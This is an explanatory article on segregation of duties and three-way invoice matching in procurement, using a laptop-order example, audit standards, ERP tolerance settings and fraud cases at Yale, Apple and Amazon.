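# Segregation of duties and three-way matching in corporate procurement

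## How a company orders, receives and pays for goods

Procurement is the process by which an organization buys goods and services from outside suppliers. In all but the smallest companies, one employee usually requests a purchase, a manager approves the spending, a clerk receives the goods and a separate office pays the bill, often in a different building. Whoever pays has usually not seen the goods and has to rely on what colleagues and the supplier wrote down. Checking every delivery in person would rarely be practical for an organization that buys in large volumes. UC Davis, a campus of the University of California, pays about $4 million in invoices each day.

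A company can pay for goods that nobody ordered or that never arrived, and its accounts may still look normal. Two controls guard against this. Segregation of duties divides the steps of a transaction among different parties, so that no one party can both commit and conceal an error or fraud. The three-way match compares the company's order, its own record of the delivery and the supplier's invoice, and the company pays only if they agree.

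### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a company needs 100 laptops, at $1,000 each.

The purchase starts with a requisition, an internal request from the department that wants the laptops. It states the item, the quantity, the reason and the budget to be charged. A manager with authority over that budget then approves or refuses it. Companies commonly set a limit on this authority, and a more senior person must also approve anything above it. Approval earmarks the money internally but does not oblige the company to buy from any supplier.

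The purchasing department next turns the approved requisition into a purchase order, which states what the company agrees to buy, in what quantity and at what price. In this example, the order is for 100 laptops at $1,000 each, or $100,000 in all. It is the first document to go outside the company and the first with much legal weight. In the United States, the sale of goods falls under the Uniform Commercial Code, which each state enacts in its own version. Under New York's text, in the New York State Senate's *Offer and Acceptance in Formation of Contract* (2014), an order for prompt shipment is ordinarily an offer, which the seller can accept by promising to ship or by shipping. The company may therefore have a contract before the supplier replies. Shipping the wrong goods also counts as acceptance, unless the seller tells the buyer in good time that the shipment is only an accommodation,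 meaning a substitute the buyer can refuse. A supplier that ships 65 laptops in response to an order for 100, without explanation, has probably agreed to supply all 100 and failed to do so.

A carrier brings the laptops to the company's loading dock, usually with the supplier's packing slip. A receiving clerk counts them and creates a goods receipt, the company's own record of what arrived, how many and when. The supplier delivers 65 laptops and the clerk records 65. Once the company accepts them, it owes $65,000, even if it has not yet been billed.

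The supplier then sends an invoice for 100 laptops, totaling $100,000. The company should treat the invoice as only a claim until accounts payable, the office that pays suppliers, has checked it. The University System of Georgia's *Controls, Documentation, and Assembly of Documents* (2010) lists the documents that this office should receive or be able to view on screen, including the requisition, purchase order, receiving record and invoice. Payment comes last and is the hardest step to reverse.

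If accounts payable pays this invoice in full, the company loses $35,000. The purchase order and the invoice both list 100 laptops for $100,000, so comparing only those two would not reveal the shortfall. Of the company's own documents, only the goods receipt shows that 65 laptops arrived.

There may be an innocent explanation. The supplier might have had 65 laptops in stock, put the other 35 on back order, and let its billing software charge for all 100. The documents would look the same if the supplier were dishonest. The accounts payable clerk can't tell which happened, and doesn't need to know to hold the invoice.

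### How money is lost

Short delivery is only one way for a purchase to go wrong. The main ones, applied to the laptops, are these:

- Fictitious supplier: someone invents a supplier, or impersonates a real one, and collects payment for laptops that it never supplied.
- Short delivery: the supplier sends 65 laptops and charges for 100.
- Overbilling: the supplier delivers all 100 but charges $1,100 each, against an agreed price of $1,000.
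- Duplicate invoice: the supplier bills the same $100,000 twice, perhaps under a slightly different invoice number, and the company pays both times.
- Diverted goods: all 100 laptops arrive, and an employee sells 20 of them.
- Kickback: an employee in purchasing agrees to pay $1,200 per laptop, and the supplier hands that employee a share of the extra $20,000.
- Plain error: someone types 100 instead of 10, or miscounts a pallet.

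Figures on the fraudulent items in that list come mainly from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. In a billing scheme, an employee gets the employer to pay an invoice that is fictitious, inflated or for personal purchases. These schemes appeared in 21% of cases, with a median loss of $90,000, and the median scheme ran for 14 months before anyone detected it. Theft or misuse of non-cash assets appeared in 23% of cases, with a median loss of $75,000. Corruption, which includes kickbacks on invoices, appeared in 45%, with a median loss of $150,000.

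These categories cover much more than purchasing. Noncash theft includes stolen customer data as well as stolen laptops, and corruption includes extortion and bid rigging. The sample contains only insider frauds that someone discovered and an examiner chose to report, so it can't be used to estimate how often suppliers cheat without inside help or how often an honest invoice is wrong. ACFE's figure of 5% of revenue lost to fraud each year is the examiners' own estimate, not a sum of actual losses.

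In 39% of the cases the perpetrators created fraudulent physical documents to hide what they were doing, and in 28% they created fraudulent electronic ones. These figures matter for any control that compares documents.

Large losses can also occur when the goods are real. Jamie Petrone, a finance director in the emergency medicine department of Yale's medical school, had authority to make and approve certain purchases below $10,000. According to the IRS's *Former Yale Med School employee who stole 40 million dollars in electronics* (2022), by 2013 Petrone was ordering computer hardware from Yale's vendors or having subordinates order it. She claimed that the hardware was for medical studies and similar uses, but arranged to ship it to a reseller in another state, which paid her company. Yale lost about $40.5 million. If every order stayed under the limit, reaching that total took more than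 4,000 orders; the 100 laptops in the example would have needed 12. Nothing in the IRS account suggests that the vendors, which were real companies, cheated.

In another case, a fraudster diverted payments for real goods. Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian citizen, registered a company in Latvia with the same name as an Asian hardware manufacturer. Emails that seemed to come from the manufacturer directed two of its customers to send what they owed to the Latvian company's bank accounts. The Justice Department's *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison* puts the total at over $120 million between about 2013 and 2015. Fortune (2017) identified the customers as Facebook and Google, and the manufacturer as Quanta, from which both bought servers. Google said it had recovered its money, and Facebook said it had recovered most of what it lost. Because the debts were genuine, an accounts payable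 clerk could have checked every quantity and price, found them all correct, and still paid the wrong company.

### Stopping a loss and finding one

Accountants call a company's arrangements for guarding against such losses internal control. The usual definition comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which is funded by five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), COSO defines internal control as a process, carried out by a company's board, managers and staff, that gives "reasonable assurance" that the company will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance.

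These controls can give only reasonable assurance, because people make mistakes, colleagues conspire, senior managers overrule the procedure, and checking costs money. Confirming that a $15 cable arrived is not worthwhile if the check costs $50. US securities law defines reasonable assurance as the level that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs.

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 requires American public companies to keep such controls. Among other things, the controls must give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorization, and that the company compares its recorded assets with the assets that exist at reasonable intervals and acts on any difference. For the laptops, this means someone must periodically check in person that they match the records.

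The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, distinguishes preventive from detective controls in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). Preventive controls aim to avoid an unwanted event before it happens, while detective controls aim to discover it afterwards, soon enough to correct it. For example, a company can prevent duplicate payments by giving every invoice a unique number, so that the payment software can refuse the same bill a second time. A recovery audit, which is a search of past payments for money the company should not have paid, is a detective control. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally more cost-effective and work well against fraud and improper payments.

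The same check can often either prevent an overpayment or detect one, depending on when somebody does it. If accounts payable compares the 65 units on the goods receipt with the 100 on the invoice before paying, the company avoids overpaying by $35,000. If an auditor makes the same comparison a month later, the company has to ask the supplier for a refund, which it is unlikely to get if the supplier is fictitious.

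Some losses can only be detected after they happen. If an employee steals laptops that the company ordered, received and paid for correctly, the purchasing documents are all accurate. UC Davis advises its departments to count their inventory periodically and compare the count with the records, which would reveal the missing laptops.

### Software that keeps the records and software that acts

In most large companies, the documents described above are entries in an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which holds the company's orders, receipts, invoices and payments. The receiving clerk opens the purchase order in the system and enters 65 as the quantity received. When the invoice arrives, the software can find the order and the receipt by their shared number and compare all three. The system also controls what each user can do. For example, the clerk's login might permit posting a goods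 receipt but not changing a purchase order or releasing a payment.

GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because human error affects them less. That is surely true of the arithmetic, but not of the entries people type in. If only 65 laptops arrive and the clerk types 100 out of habit, the three records will agree and the software will clear a payment of $100,000.

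Companies have also long used software to take some of these steps. Older software follows fixed rules, such as scheduling the payment if the amounts agree and queuing the invoice for a person to examine if they differ. An AI agent, by contrast, is software built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. Someone gives the agent a goal, and it works out the steps largely on its own and takes actions such as sending orders or posting records.

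COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) treats both uses as ordinary business practice. It lists matching supplier invoices to purchase orders among its examples of how companies use generative AI, and it has a separate category for agents that coordinate and carry out multi-step tasks with minimal human input. Unlike rule-based bots, which follow static logic, generative systems produce probabilistic outputs and can be "confidently wrong", so COSO advises companies to treat their outputs as claims that need validation. In its discussion of fraud, COSO adds that agents bring their own risks, which arise from their authority and autonomy.

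A company might want an agent to handle the laptop order because it could do each step in seconds, at any hour. The agent could read the department's request, compare suppliers' prices and send the purchase order. A week later it could read the carrier's delivery email, post the goods receipt and clear the invoice. An ERP system will accept a goods receipt from any login with permission to post one, whether a person or a program is using it.

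When people handle ordering, receiving and payment, the company checks an invoice for 100 laptops against the record of a clerk who counted 65 at the loading dock and had no part in placing the order. What happens to these checks when one agent performs several of the steps?

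## Segregation of duties: which tasks are kept apart and why

Segregation of duties is meant to prevent any one party from both taking something and hiding that it is gone. Combining two steps of a purchase is often harmless. For example, the employee who writes the requisition for 100 laptops can also phone the supplier about a late shipment. To find the combinations that are risky, accountants sort the work of a transaction into four functions.

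### The four functions

- Authorizing: deciding that something may go ahead, such as a requisition, a new supplier or a payment.
- Custody: holding an asset or being able to move it. A storeroom worker has custody of the laptops, and whoever can release a bank transfer has custody of the company's cash.
- Recording: entering orders, goods receipts, invoices and payments in the books.
- Reconciling: comparing the books with something outside them, such as a bank statement or a count of the shelves.

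Standard setters divide the work in slightly different ways. COSO lists recording, authorizing, approving, and handling the related asset. The GAO standards, known as the Green Book, list authorizing, processing and recording, reviewing, and handling assets. Neither list names reconciling, though GAO's "reviewing" covers some of it and COSO describes reconciliation elsewhere as a separate control. Reconciling also belongs among the duties kept apart, because a thief who does it can hide the discrepancy at the final check.

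Companies separate the job of storing goods from the job of keeping the inventory records, because one employee doing both could steal goods and hide the loss. If a storeroom worker takes home 20 of a company's 100 laptops, the inventory list still shows 100, and the next count will come up 20 short. A bookkeeper in another office could write off 20 laptops as scrapped, but would gain nothing, since the laptops would still be on the shelf. An employee with both jobs could take the laptops and write them off, and the next count would match the list at 80. When the jobs are divided, the same theft takes two dishonest people, and one of them has to risk asking the other.

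COSO points out that honest mistakes are also more likely to be found when more than one person performs or reviews the steps. A clerk who typed 100 instead of 65 may well miss the mistake when rechecking the entry.

### Pairs of tasks that conflict

The four functions imply that certain pairs of purchasing tasks should go to different employees. Large companies keep much longer versions of this table, based on the permissions in their ERP systems.

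| One employee can | The same employee can also | Fraud this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Create a supplier in the system | Approve payments | Invent a supplier and pay its invoices |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Release payments | Send money owed to a real supplier to a private account |
| Request a purchase | Approve it | Buy goods for personal use |
| Choose the supplier | Approve the price | Accept an inflated price in return for a kickback |
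| Place orders | Record deliveries | Send goods to a private address and confirm that they reached the company |
| Record deliveries | Approve payments | Confirm 100 laptops when 65 arrived, pay for 100 and split the difference with the supplier |
| Hold stock | Keep the inventory records | Take laptops and write them off as scrapped |
| Release payments | Reconcile the bank account | Make a private payment and mark it as matched to a genuine invoice |

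A company that can separate only a few tasks should probably start by keeping supplier creation apart from payment approval. An employee who can do both can take the full $100,000 of a fictitious laptop order without an accomplice or any goods, using only a bank account in another name. A kickback requires a real supplier to take part, and most of the money usually pays for real goods.

In an ERP system, segregation of duties depends on who has which permissions. COSO warns that unless a company restricts access properly, people can override its controls and duties may not be segregated. For example, it says a company should reject a salesperson's request for access to change product prices or commission rates. The equivalent in purchasing might be a buyer who asks for permission to post goods receipts because the loading dock is busy.

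### Dual approval, least privilege and job rotation

People often confuse segregation with dual approval, in which two people perform the same step. For instance, two managers might both have to sign a $100,000 order. GAO suggests approval from several levels or units for riskier transactions. The second approver judges the same question as the first, usually from the same papers. If both managers see only the requisition, neither will know whether 65 laptops arrived or 100, but a receiving clerk can tell them.

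*Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) describes a hand-held device used to authorize payment instructions between financial institutions. After a clerk typed in a payment, one officer from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team had to approve it before the device would produce an eight-digit code that served as a signature. Each day, managers activated one or two officers from each team, which made it harder for a dishonest pair to plan ahead. Several thousand devices were in use, and auditors widely accepted them.

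Yet the device allowed the same officer to enter a payment and approve it, and the safeguard was the officer from the other team. For small branches, the manufacturer suggested that a manager could also serve as an authorizing officer, which meant giving one person two identities on the device. Nash and Poland assumed that some institutions accepted this because nobody in a small branch could switch roles improperly without colleagues noticing. If so, those institutions relied on colleagues to notice misuse, since the device could not detect that both identities belonged to one person.

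Least privilege means giving each user only the permissions their job requires. It supports segregation of duties because people can't misuse permissions they lack. However, it doesn't limit which duties a job can combine. If a company hires someone to both order and receive laptops, that person gets only those two permissions under least privilege, but the two duties still conflict.

Companies rotate employees between jobs so that a successor may notice what a predecessor was hiding, but rotation can also undo the separation of duties. For example, a clerk who moves from receiving to accounts payable may be given an invoice for a delivery that the same clerk recorded the week before. The clerk would then handle both the receipt and the invoice for one purchase, despite never having held both jobs at once.

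### Static and dynamic separation

Whether the clerk may process that invoice depends on the kind of separation the company uses. Static separation bars a person from holding both roles at the same time, while dynamic separation allows this but bars them from using both roles on the same transaction. If the company removed the clerk's old permissions after the job change, processing the invoice would comply with a static rule but break a dynamic one.

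Nash and Poland were responding to the computer scientists David Clark and David Wilson, who saw separation as an indirect way to make a company's records match reality. In Nash and Poland's example, an office processes invoices in three steps. Someone enters the invoice, someone verifies that the goods arrived and the price is right, and someone authorizes payment. Under static separation, only data entry clerks enter invoices, only purchasing officers verify them and only supervisors authorize payment.

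Real offices, they argued, don't usually work like that. A purchasing officer with nothing to do will help with a backlog of data entry, and a supervisor may verify an invoice that is unusually complex. According to Nash and Poland, what never happens is that an officer verifies an invoice that the same officer entered. "Never" is surely too strong, but the rule they drew from it is clear. A person may perform a task on an item if two conditions hold:

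1. The person has authority to perform that type of task on that item.
2. The person has performed no other task on it.

To enforce this, they proposed that each invoice carry an electronic label with a space for every type of task. Suppose officer A enters the invoice for the laptops, and the software writes A's name in the space for entry. A has authority to verify invoices but can't verify this one, so officer B does it, and the software writes B's name in the second space. Supervisor C can authorize payments and is not yet on the label, so C may authorize this one. If someone later corrects the quantity from 100 to 65, the software can clear the names beside any task that relied on the old figure, and people must do those tasks again.

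If officers may enter invoices and officers may verify them, software that checks only job titles will let the same officer do both for one invoice. Nash and Poland's paper arose from a dispute over this problem. Other researchers had argued that security models built for the military, which sort users and data into fixed categories, could enforce commercial controls with few additions. Nash and Poland replied that fixed categories could not keep track of who had already handled a particular invoice.

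The rule that whoever verifies an invoice may not authorize its payment is hard to follow during lunch breaks. Suppose supervisor C has verified an invoice and is the only person in the office who can authorize its payment. Under the rule, the invoice must wait. Nash and Poland expected people to break such a rule, for example by "borrowing" passwords, so they proposed letting another qualified person, such as officer B, repeat the verification. B's name replaces C's on the label, B takes over responsibility for that step, and C can authorize payment. This is better than sharing a password because the label still names two people. But B has a strong incentive to approve the invoice without checking it, because a supervisor is waiting and the invoice has already been verified once.

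For purchasing, the scheme has a more serious gap. The label on an invoice lists only what people did to that invoice, and who created the supplier is in a different record. An employee who invented a supplier could therefore approve its first invoice. To close the gap, the company needs either a static ban on one person holding permission both to create suppliers and to approve invoices, or software that traces each invoice back to whoever created and approved the supplier.

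Static separation is also easier to audit, since an auditor can check one list of permissions instead of the history of every transaction. But it is less flexible, and a small office may not have enough people for it.

### What the rules require

The principle is older than any of the current rules. British and American auditors of the early twentieth century called it internal check, meaning that clerks' work was arranged so that one person's entries could be used to test another's. Auditors valued it because the better a company's internal check, the fewer entries they had to examine. A similar rule applies under *AS 2201*, the current American standard for auditing internal control, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of public companies. An auditor with enough evidence that the controls work can ordinarily do less work on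 the financial statements themselves.

That audit exists because of section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §7262*, each annual report must state that management is responsible for internal control over financial reporting and give management's assessment of how well the controls worked. The company's auditor must then attest to that assessment, unless the company is exempt as a smaller or newer issuer.

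Segregation of duties enters the Section 404 assessment through the framework management uses, since Section 404 itself does not mention it. The PCAOB tells the auditor to use the same framework, which for most American companies is COSO's. *Internal Control* (2013), the summary of COSO's current version, sets out 17 principles. Under the tenth, which concerns control activities, management separates incompatible duties or, where this is not practical, develops alternatives. GAO's Green Book gives federal agencies much the same guidance. Neither text contains a table of forbidden pairs, so each organization has to decide which duties are incompatible.

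An auditor working under section 404 looks for material weaknesses, which are flaws serious enough that a significant error in the financial statements could get through. If even one exists, the company's controls cannot be considered effective. The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider whether the controls address fraud and management override, in which a senior person bypasses the procedure. It notes that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than error.

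Fewer companies may soon need an auditor to attest to their internal controls. King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes a May 2026 proposal from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of public companies. The proposal would raise the threshold for a "large accelerated filer" from $700 million to $2 billion and exempt non-accelerated filers from the auditor's attestation. The Center for Audit Quality cites an SEC estimate that about 60% of the companies now subject to attestation would become exempt. Management at those companies would still have to assess its own controls.

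### When there are too few people

A company with one bookkeeper can't divide the bookkeeper's work among four people. COSO and GAO both accept this, and ask companies that can't separate duties to use other checks, such as later review or a physical count. They call these checks alternative control activities, though accountants more often call them compensating controls.

In COSO's example, a company that has to let the salesperson change prices can have someone unconnected with sales periodically review which prices changed and why. If a small company's bookkeeper creates supplier records, enters invoices and pays them, the owner could get statements directly from the bank, look through each month's new suppliers, and count the laptops now and then.

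These checks mostly work after the money has gone. If the owner reviews new suppliers on the last day of each month, a bookkeeper who invents one on the first has nearly a month to collect payments. GAO tells managers who can't put a preventive control in place to strengthen their detective controls and carry them out sooner. Even a slow review could be an improvement, since the median billing scheme in the ACFE's cases lasted 14 months.

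A review must also cover purchases of the size where losses could occur. COSO gives the example of a purchasing manager who reviews every purchase over $1 million, which may limit the largest errors but leaves smaller purchases unexamined. At Yale, Jamie Petrone had authority over purchases below $10,000, so a review that began at $10,000 would have missed any order she kept under that limit.

The PCAOB's standard lets auditors rely on some work by a company's own staff, but not on the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. The same test makes sense for choosing the reviewer in a compensating control. A bookkeeper's assistant is a poor choice to review the bookkeeper, even though the assistant may understand the invoices better than the owner does.

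In its standard, the PCAOB accepts that a smaller, less complex company may achieve its control objectives differently from a large one. Senior managers at small companies often perform controls themselves, which makes override a particular concern. The PCAOB suggests that closer oversight by the board's audit committee might help.

### An Apple buyer and an Amazon manager

Two of the world's largest companies lost millions of dollars to employees who held conflicting duties, so a shortage of staff can't explain every failure to separate duties.

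Dhirendra Prasad worked for Apple from 2008 to 2018, mostly as a buyer. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Notice of Related Case in a Criminal Action* (2022), he received internal orders, requested and reviewed quotes, negotiated terms, selected vendors and placed purchase orders. He also entered the invoice amounts into the system, and Apple paid the vendors based on those amounts. One person therefore chose the supplier, placed the order and recorded the bill, so if Apple had compared the order with the invoice, it would have been comparing two sets of figures from the same employee.

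According to the IRS's *Former Apple employee admits defrauding Apple of more than $17 million* (2022), Prasad admitted taking kickbacks, inflating invoices, stealing parts and causing Apple to pay for things it never received. The schemes ran from as early as 2011 until 2018. In one, from about 2016, Prasad had components shipped from Apple's stock in a Nevada warehouse to a vendor, Robert Gary Hansen, who repackaged them and sent them back. Prasad created purchase orders for the components, Hansen submitted invoices, and Apple paid for parts it already owned. In a similar scheme in 2013, another vendor stripped components from Apple's own motherboards and sold them back to Apple.

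A separate receiving clerk would not necessarily have stopped either scheme. Real parts reached the warehouse, so an honest clerk could have counted them correctly and recorded a delivery that matched the order. The more important conflict was that Prasad could both have stock sent out of Apple's warehouse and buy it back. Apple would have had a better chance of stopping the schemes if someone else had needed to authorize outgoing shipments or had compared them with deliveries.

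Judging by what prosecutors have published, separating the duties would have been harder for the payments for goods that never arrived. They don't explain whether anyone at Apple recorded a false delivery or whether Apple paid without a delivery record. In the IRS's *Former Apple employee sentenced to prison for conspiracy to defraud Apple* (2023), prosecutors say that Prasad had substantial discretion to make decisions alone and used inside knowledge of Apple's fraud detection to avoid it. The judge sentenced Prasad to three years in prison and ordered him to repay Apple $17,398,104. Apple's sales exceeded $260 billion in 2018 alone, so a loss of this size was far too small to distort the financial statements, which a section 404 audit is meant to protect.

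At Amazon, different people entered and approved vendors, but the approver managed the people who entered them. The Atlanta U.S. Attorney's Office's *Mastermind of $10 million Amazon fraud scheme sentenced to 16 years* explains that Kayricka Wortham, an operations manager at a warehouse in Smyrna, Georgia, gave details of fake vendors to subordinates who did not know about the scheme and asked them to enter the details in Amazon's system. Wortham then approved the vendors. She and her accomplices submitted invoices for goods and services that nobody had supplied, and Wortham approved those too.

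One person entered each supplier and another approved it, as a rule on segregation might require, but the separation was only nominal because the subordinates were typing in what their manager had given them. Nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests they were supposed to check whether the vendors existed. Wortham approved both the suppliers and the payments to them, which are the two duties in the first row of the table above. The fraud ran from about January to June 2022, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Jury convicts owner of Amazon delivery business for fraud schemes*, and Amazon paid out about $9.4 million. The court ordered Wortham to repay $9,469,731.45.

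The case also shows a weakness in COSO's reasoning that fraud requires collusion once a company divides key responsibilities between at least two employees. Wortham deceived her subordinates rather than colluding with them, and as their supervisor she could tell them what to enter. Dividing a task between two people provides little protection if one takes instructions from the other and cannot check the facts independently.

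Wortham did have willing accomplices elsewhere in the company. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Amazon employees plead guilty to $10 million fraud*, a loss prevention lead, whose job included monitoring security risks, supplied names to use as contacts for the fake vendors. Prosecutors also alleged that an operations manager at another Amazon site approved fake vendors and invoices. If Amazon had barred managers from approving invoices from suppliers they had approved themselves, Wortham would have needed a second corrupt manager before Amazon paid the first invoice, though the two could then have split the approvals between them.

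## Three-way matching: how orders, receipts and invoices are compared

When a company divides its duties, the purchase order, goods receipt and invoice come from three different parties, and the three-way match compares them before payment. Clerks once did this with paper copies, and some still do, but most large companies now automate it in their ERP system.

The three-way match is the most common kind, according to *Matching*, a training chapter from the ERP vendor Workday. Companies also use a two-way match, which omits the goods receipt, for purchases such as services that involve no physical goods. For expensive goods that need testing, they may add an inspection report for a four-way match.

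### The tests

An invoice may have many lines, and the software checks each one against a line of the purchase order:

1. Find the purchase order, normally from the number quoted on the invoice.
2. Check that the supplier and the item are the ones on the order.
3. Compare the invoiced price with the ordered price.
4. Compare the total quantity invoiced so far with the total quantity received so far.
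5. Pay if every test passes, and hold the invoice if any test fails.

The second step can produce false mismatches. Michael Gibby, a consultant who works with Oracle's ERP system, explains in *Resolving Match Exceptions in Oracle Fusion* that the software gives the order line number on an invoice priority over the supplier's item code. In his example, a hospital orders one swab kit for $199. The supplier's invoice lists the kit, plus the cup and swab inside it at $0 each, all under the same line number. The software counts three items against an order for one and holds the invoice, even though the price is correct.

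Steps 3 and 4 are arithmetic. For one line of an order, let:

- P be the unit price on the purchase order, and p the unit price on the invoice
- Q be the quantity ordered
- R be the total quantity received to date
- B be the quantity billed on earlier invoices, and q the quantity billed on this one
- t be the price tolerance, as a fraction of the ordered price
- s be the quantity tolerance, in units

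The invoice passes if all three of these hold:

- Price: p ≤ P × (1 + t)
- Quantity ordered: B + q ≤ Q + s
- Quantity received: B + q ≤ R + s

Products differ in whether they allow quantity differences. Oracle's *Invoice Tolerances* lists separate tolerances for the two quantity tests, and a company can set each in units or as a percentage. According to Microsoft's *Three-way matching*, Dynamics 365 treats any difference between the invoiced quantity and the matching receipts as an error.

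Suppose the supplier bills for all 100 laptops at the ordered price of $1,000 each, but only 65 have arrived. This is the first invoice for the order, so B is 0 and q is 100. The company allows a 2% difference in price and none in quantity. The invoice passes the price test because $1,000 is below the $1,020 limit. It also passes the test against the order, because the company ordered 100 laptops. It fails the test against receipts because it bills for 35 more laptops than the company has received, a difference of $35,000.

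However, the software holds more than the disputed $35,000. According to SAP's *Entering Invoices with Variances*, a training lesson for another widely used ERP system, a difference on one line blocks payment of the whole invoice. The supplier therefore also waits for the $65,000 it has earned and, if the same invoice included 20 monitors that arrived in perfect order, for the payment for those. This gives the supplier good reason to complain and accounts payable good reason to want the block removed.

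### Tolerances and the errors that pass

If a company set every tolerance to zero, a clerk would have to investigate each invoice that was off by a few cents. SAP advises that very small differences don't justify the research.

SAP blocks payment if an invoice exceeds the upper limit, but only displays a message if it falls below the lower limit. A supplier that undercharges by mistake therefore gets paid the lower amount. This benefits the buyer, but an unusually low price may also mean that someone has matched the invoice to the wrong order.

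Quantity limits can depend on value. SAP's *Variances in an Invoice Item* explains that the software multiplies the extra quantity by the order price and compares the result with the limit. With a $500 limit, an invoice that included one undelivered $1,000 laptop would be over the limit, while one that included 33 undelivered cables at $15 each would pass at $495. This is sensible for a single invoice, but it makes stealing from the company easier with low-priced items such as cables than with expensive ones such as laptops.

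In Oracle's system, a percentage tolerance of zero allows no difference, but an active tolerance with no value allows a difference of any size. An administrator who leaves the field empty, intending to allow no difference, therefore switches off the test.

Suppose the laptop supplier delivers all 100 laptops and bills them at $1,015 each. The limit is $1,020, so the invoice passes without an exception and the company overpays by $1,500. If a company ordered $50 million of goods a year and every supplier billed 1.5% too much, the company would lose $750,000 a year and its match would flag no price errors.

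A company needs to limit the total difference on an invoice as well as the difference on each line, because small errors can add up. In Workday's example, the company allows a $5 difference on a line and $10 on an invoice. A supplier sends an invoice with six lines, each $3 too high. Every line passes, but the total difference is $18, so the software holds the invoice.

In Gibby's slower version, a company orders a million units of a $2 item, and the supplier overcharges by $0.0005 per unit. That is far below any percentage limit, but it comes to $500 over the whole order. If the supplier bills for 200 equal deliveries separately, each invoice is only $2.50 too high. Oracle keeps a running total of these differences for the order line, so with a $25 limit it holds the eleventh invoice and all later ones. Microsoft's *Set up Accounts payable invoice matching validation* describes a similar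 check, which adds up all the invoices for an order line and compares the sum with the line's total price.

Each running total covers one order line. If the company places a new order every month, the total restarts each time, and a supplier that always bills slightly too much may never reach the limit. Finding such a supplier requires a separate report across orders, because the match does not produce one.

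Gibby suggests choosing a tolerance by modeling it on the company's own held invoices. In his example, a company with a 2% price tolerance and a $25 limit on the running total has 3,700 lines to review. Raising the limits to 7% and $60 would leave 899, and the company would pay $5,300 more. That is about $1.90 for each review avoided, which is surely less than the cost of a clerk's time. But this holds only if suppliers keep billing as before. A dishonest supplier that learned of the new limits could overcharge by up to $60 on every order line, provided it kept each price within 7% of the agreed one.

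### Partial deliveries and duplicate invoices

The quantity test uses running totals because suppliers often send an order in several shipments. If the laptop supplier had billed correctly for the 65 it delivered, the company would have paid $65,000. When the other 35 arrived, R would rise to 100, and an invoice for 35 would pass because 65 + 35 = 100.

The same arithmetic catches most duplicate invoices. If the supplier sends the bill for 65 again, perhaps with a different invoice number, the total billed becomes 130, which is more than the company has received even after the second delivery. Comparing each invoice separately with the order would miss the duplicate, since 65 is less than 100.

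A duplicate invoice can pass three-way matching if it arrives before a genuine one. Suppose a company orders 100 laptops and receives them in two deliveries of 50. The supplier bills for the first 50, then sends the same bill again under a new number. The total billed now matches the 100 laptops received, so the duplicate passes. When the genuine invoice for the second 50 arrives, it would bring the total to 150, so the software holds it even though it is correct.

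At this point the company has paid for 100 laptops and received 100, so it has lost nothing. It will lose $50,000 if somebody clears the held invoice without finding out why it failed. According to Gibby, Oracle's standard screens make this mistake easier than it should be. The accounts payable clerk sees the details of the invoice on hold but not of the one already paid, and a newer feature offers to remove the difference by having the buyer raise the purchase order to 150 laptops. The test against the goods receipt would still fail unless someone also recorded 50 laptops that never came. Gibby recommends a custom report that lists every invoice matched to the same order line.

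### The account for goods received but not yet invoiced

Goods and invoices rarely arrive on the same day, so a company needs somewhere to record a delivery it hasn't been billed for, or a bill for goods that haven't come. SAP calls this the goods receipt/invoice receipt account, or GR/IR. SAP's *Automating the Clearing Process* explains that the software posts the value of the goods to the account when they arrive, and the invoice amount to the opposite side when the invoice arrives. The two entries cancel out when they are equal.

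For the short delivery, counting goods received as positive and goods billed as negative, the account would look like this:

| Event | Posting | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 65 laptops arrive | +$65,000 | $65,000 |
| Supplier bills for 100 | −$100,000 | −$35,000 |
| The other 35 arrive | +$35,000 | $0 |

A positive balance means the company has goods it will probably have to pay for, and a negative one means a supplier has billed for something the company has no record of receiving. The account is useful even when the match fails to prevent a wrong payment. If a clerk releases the invoice and the company pays the full $100,000, the balance stays at −$35,000 until something clears it, so whoever reviews the account at month-end has a second chance to notice the missing laptops.

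SAP recommends maintaining the account monthly. The University of Toledo's internal audit checklist, *Finance and Accounting*, also includes a question about whether the software identifies delivery records that have gone too long without an invoice.

That second chance disappears if an employee clears the balance by hand. According to SAP's *GR/IR Clearing Account Maintenance*, the software adds the difference to the value of the stock if the company values its stock at a moving average price and still has enough of the item. The 65 laptops would then appear in the books at $100,000, or about $1,538 each. The account would be at zero, and the only remaining sign of the 35 missing laptops would be an unusually high unit cost.

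### How companies resolve exceptions

Many exceptions have routine causes. Gibby notes that electronic invoices usually arrive before the goods do, so an invoice can fail the match because the delivery hasn't come yet. SAP's *Releasing Blocked Invoices* describes how the software can recheck each reason for a block and release the invoice automatically once none of them applies. A quantity block could clear after a further delivery or a credit memo, which reduces the supplier's bill, and a price block could clear after a credit or a change to the price on the order.

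A credit memo for 35 laptops would settle the laptop invoice. A corrected invoice for 65 would not be enough on its own, because SAP has already recorded the first invoice, even though it has blocked payment. The new invoice would also fail because 100 laptops have already been billed.

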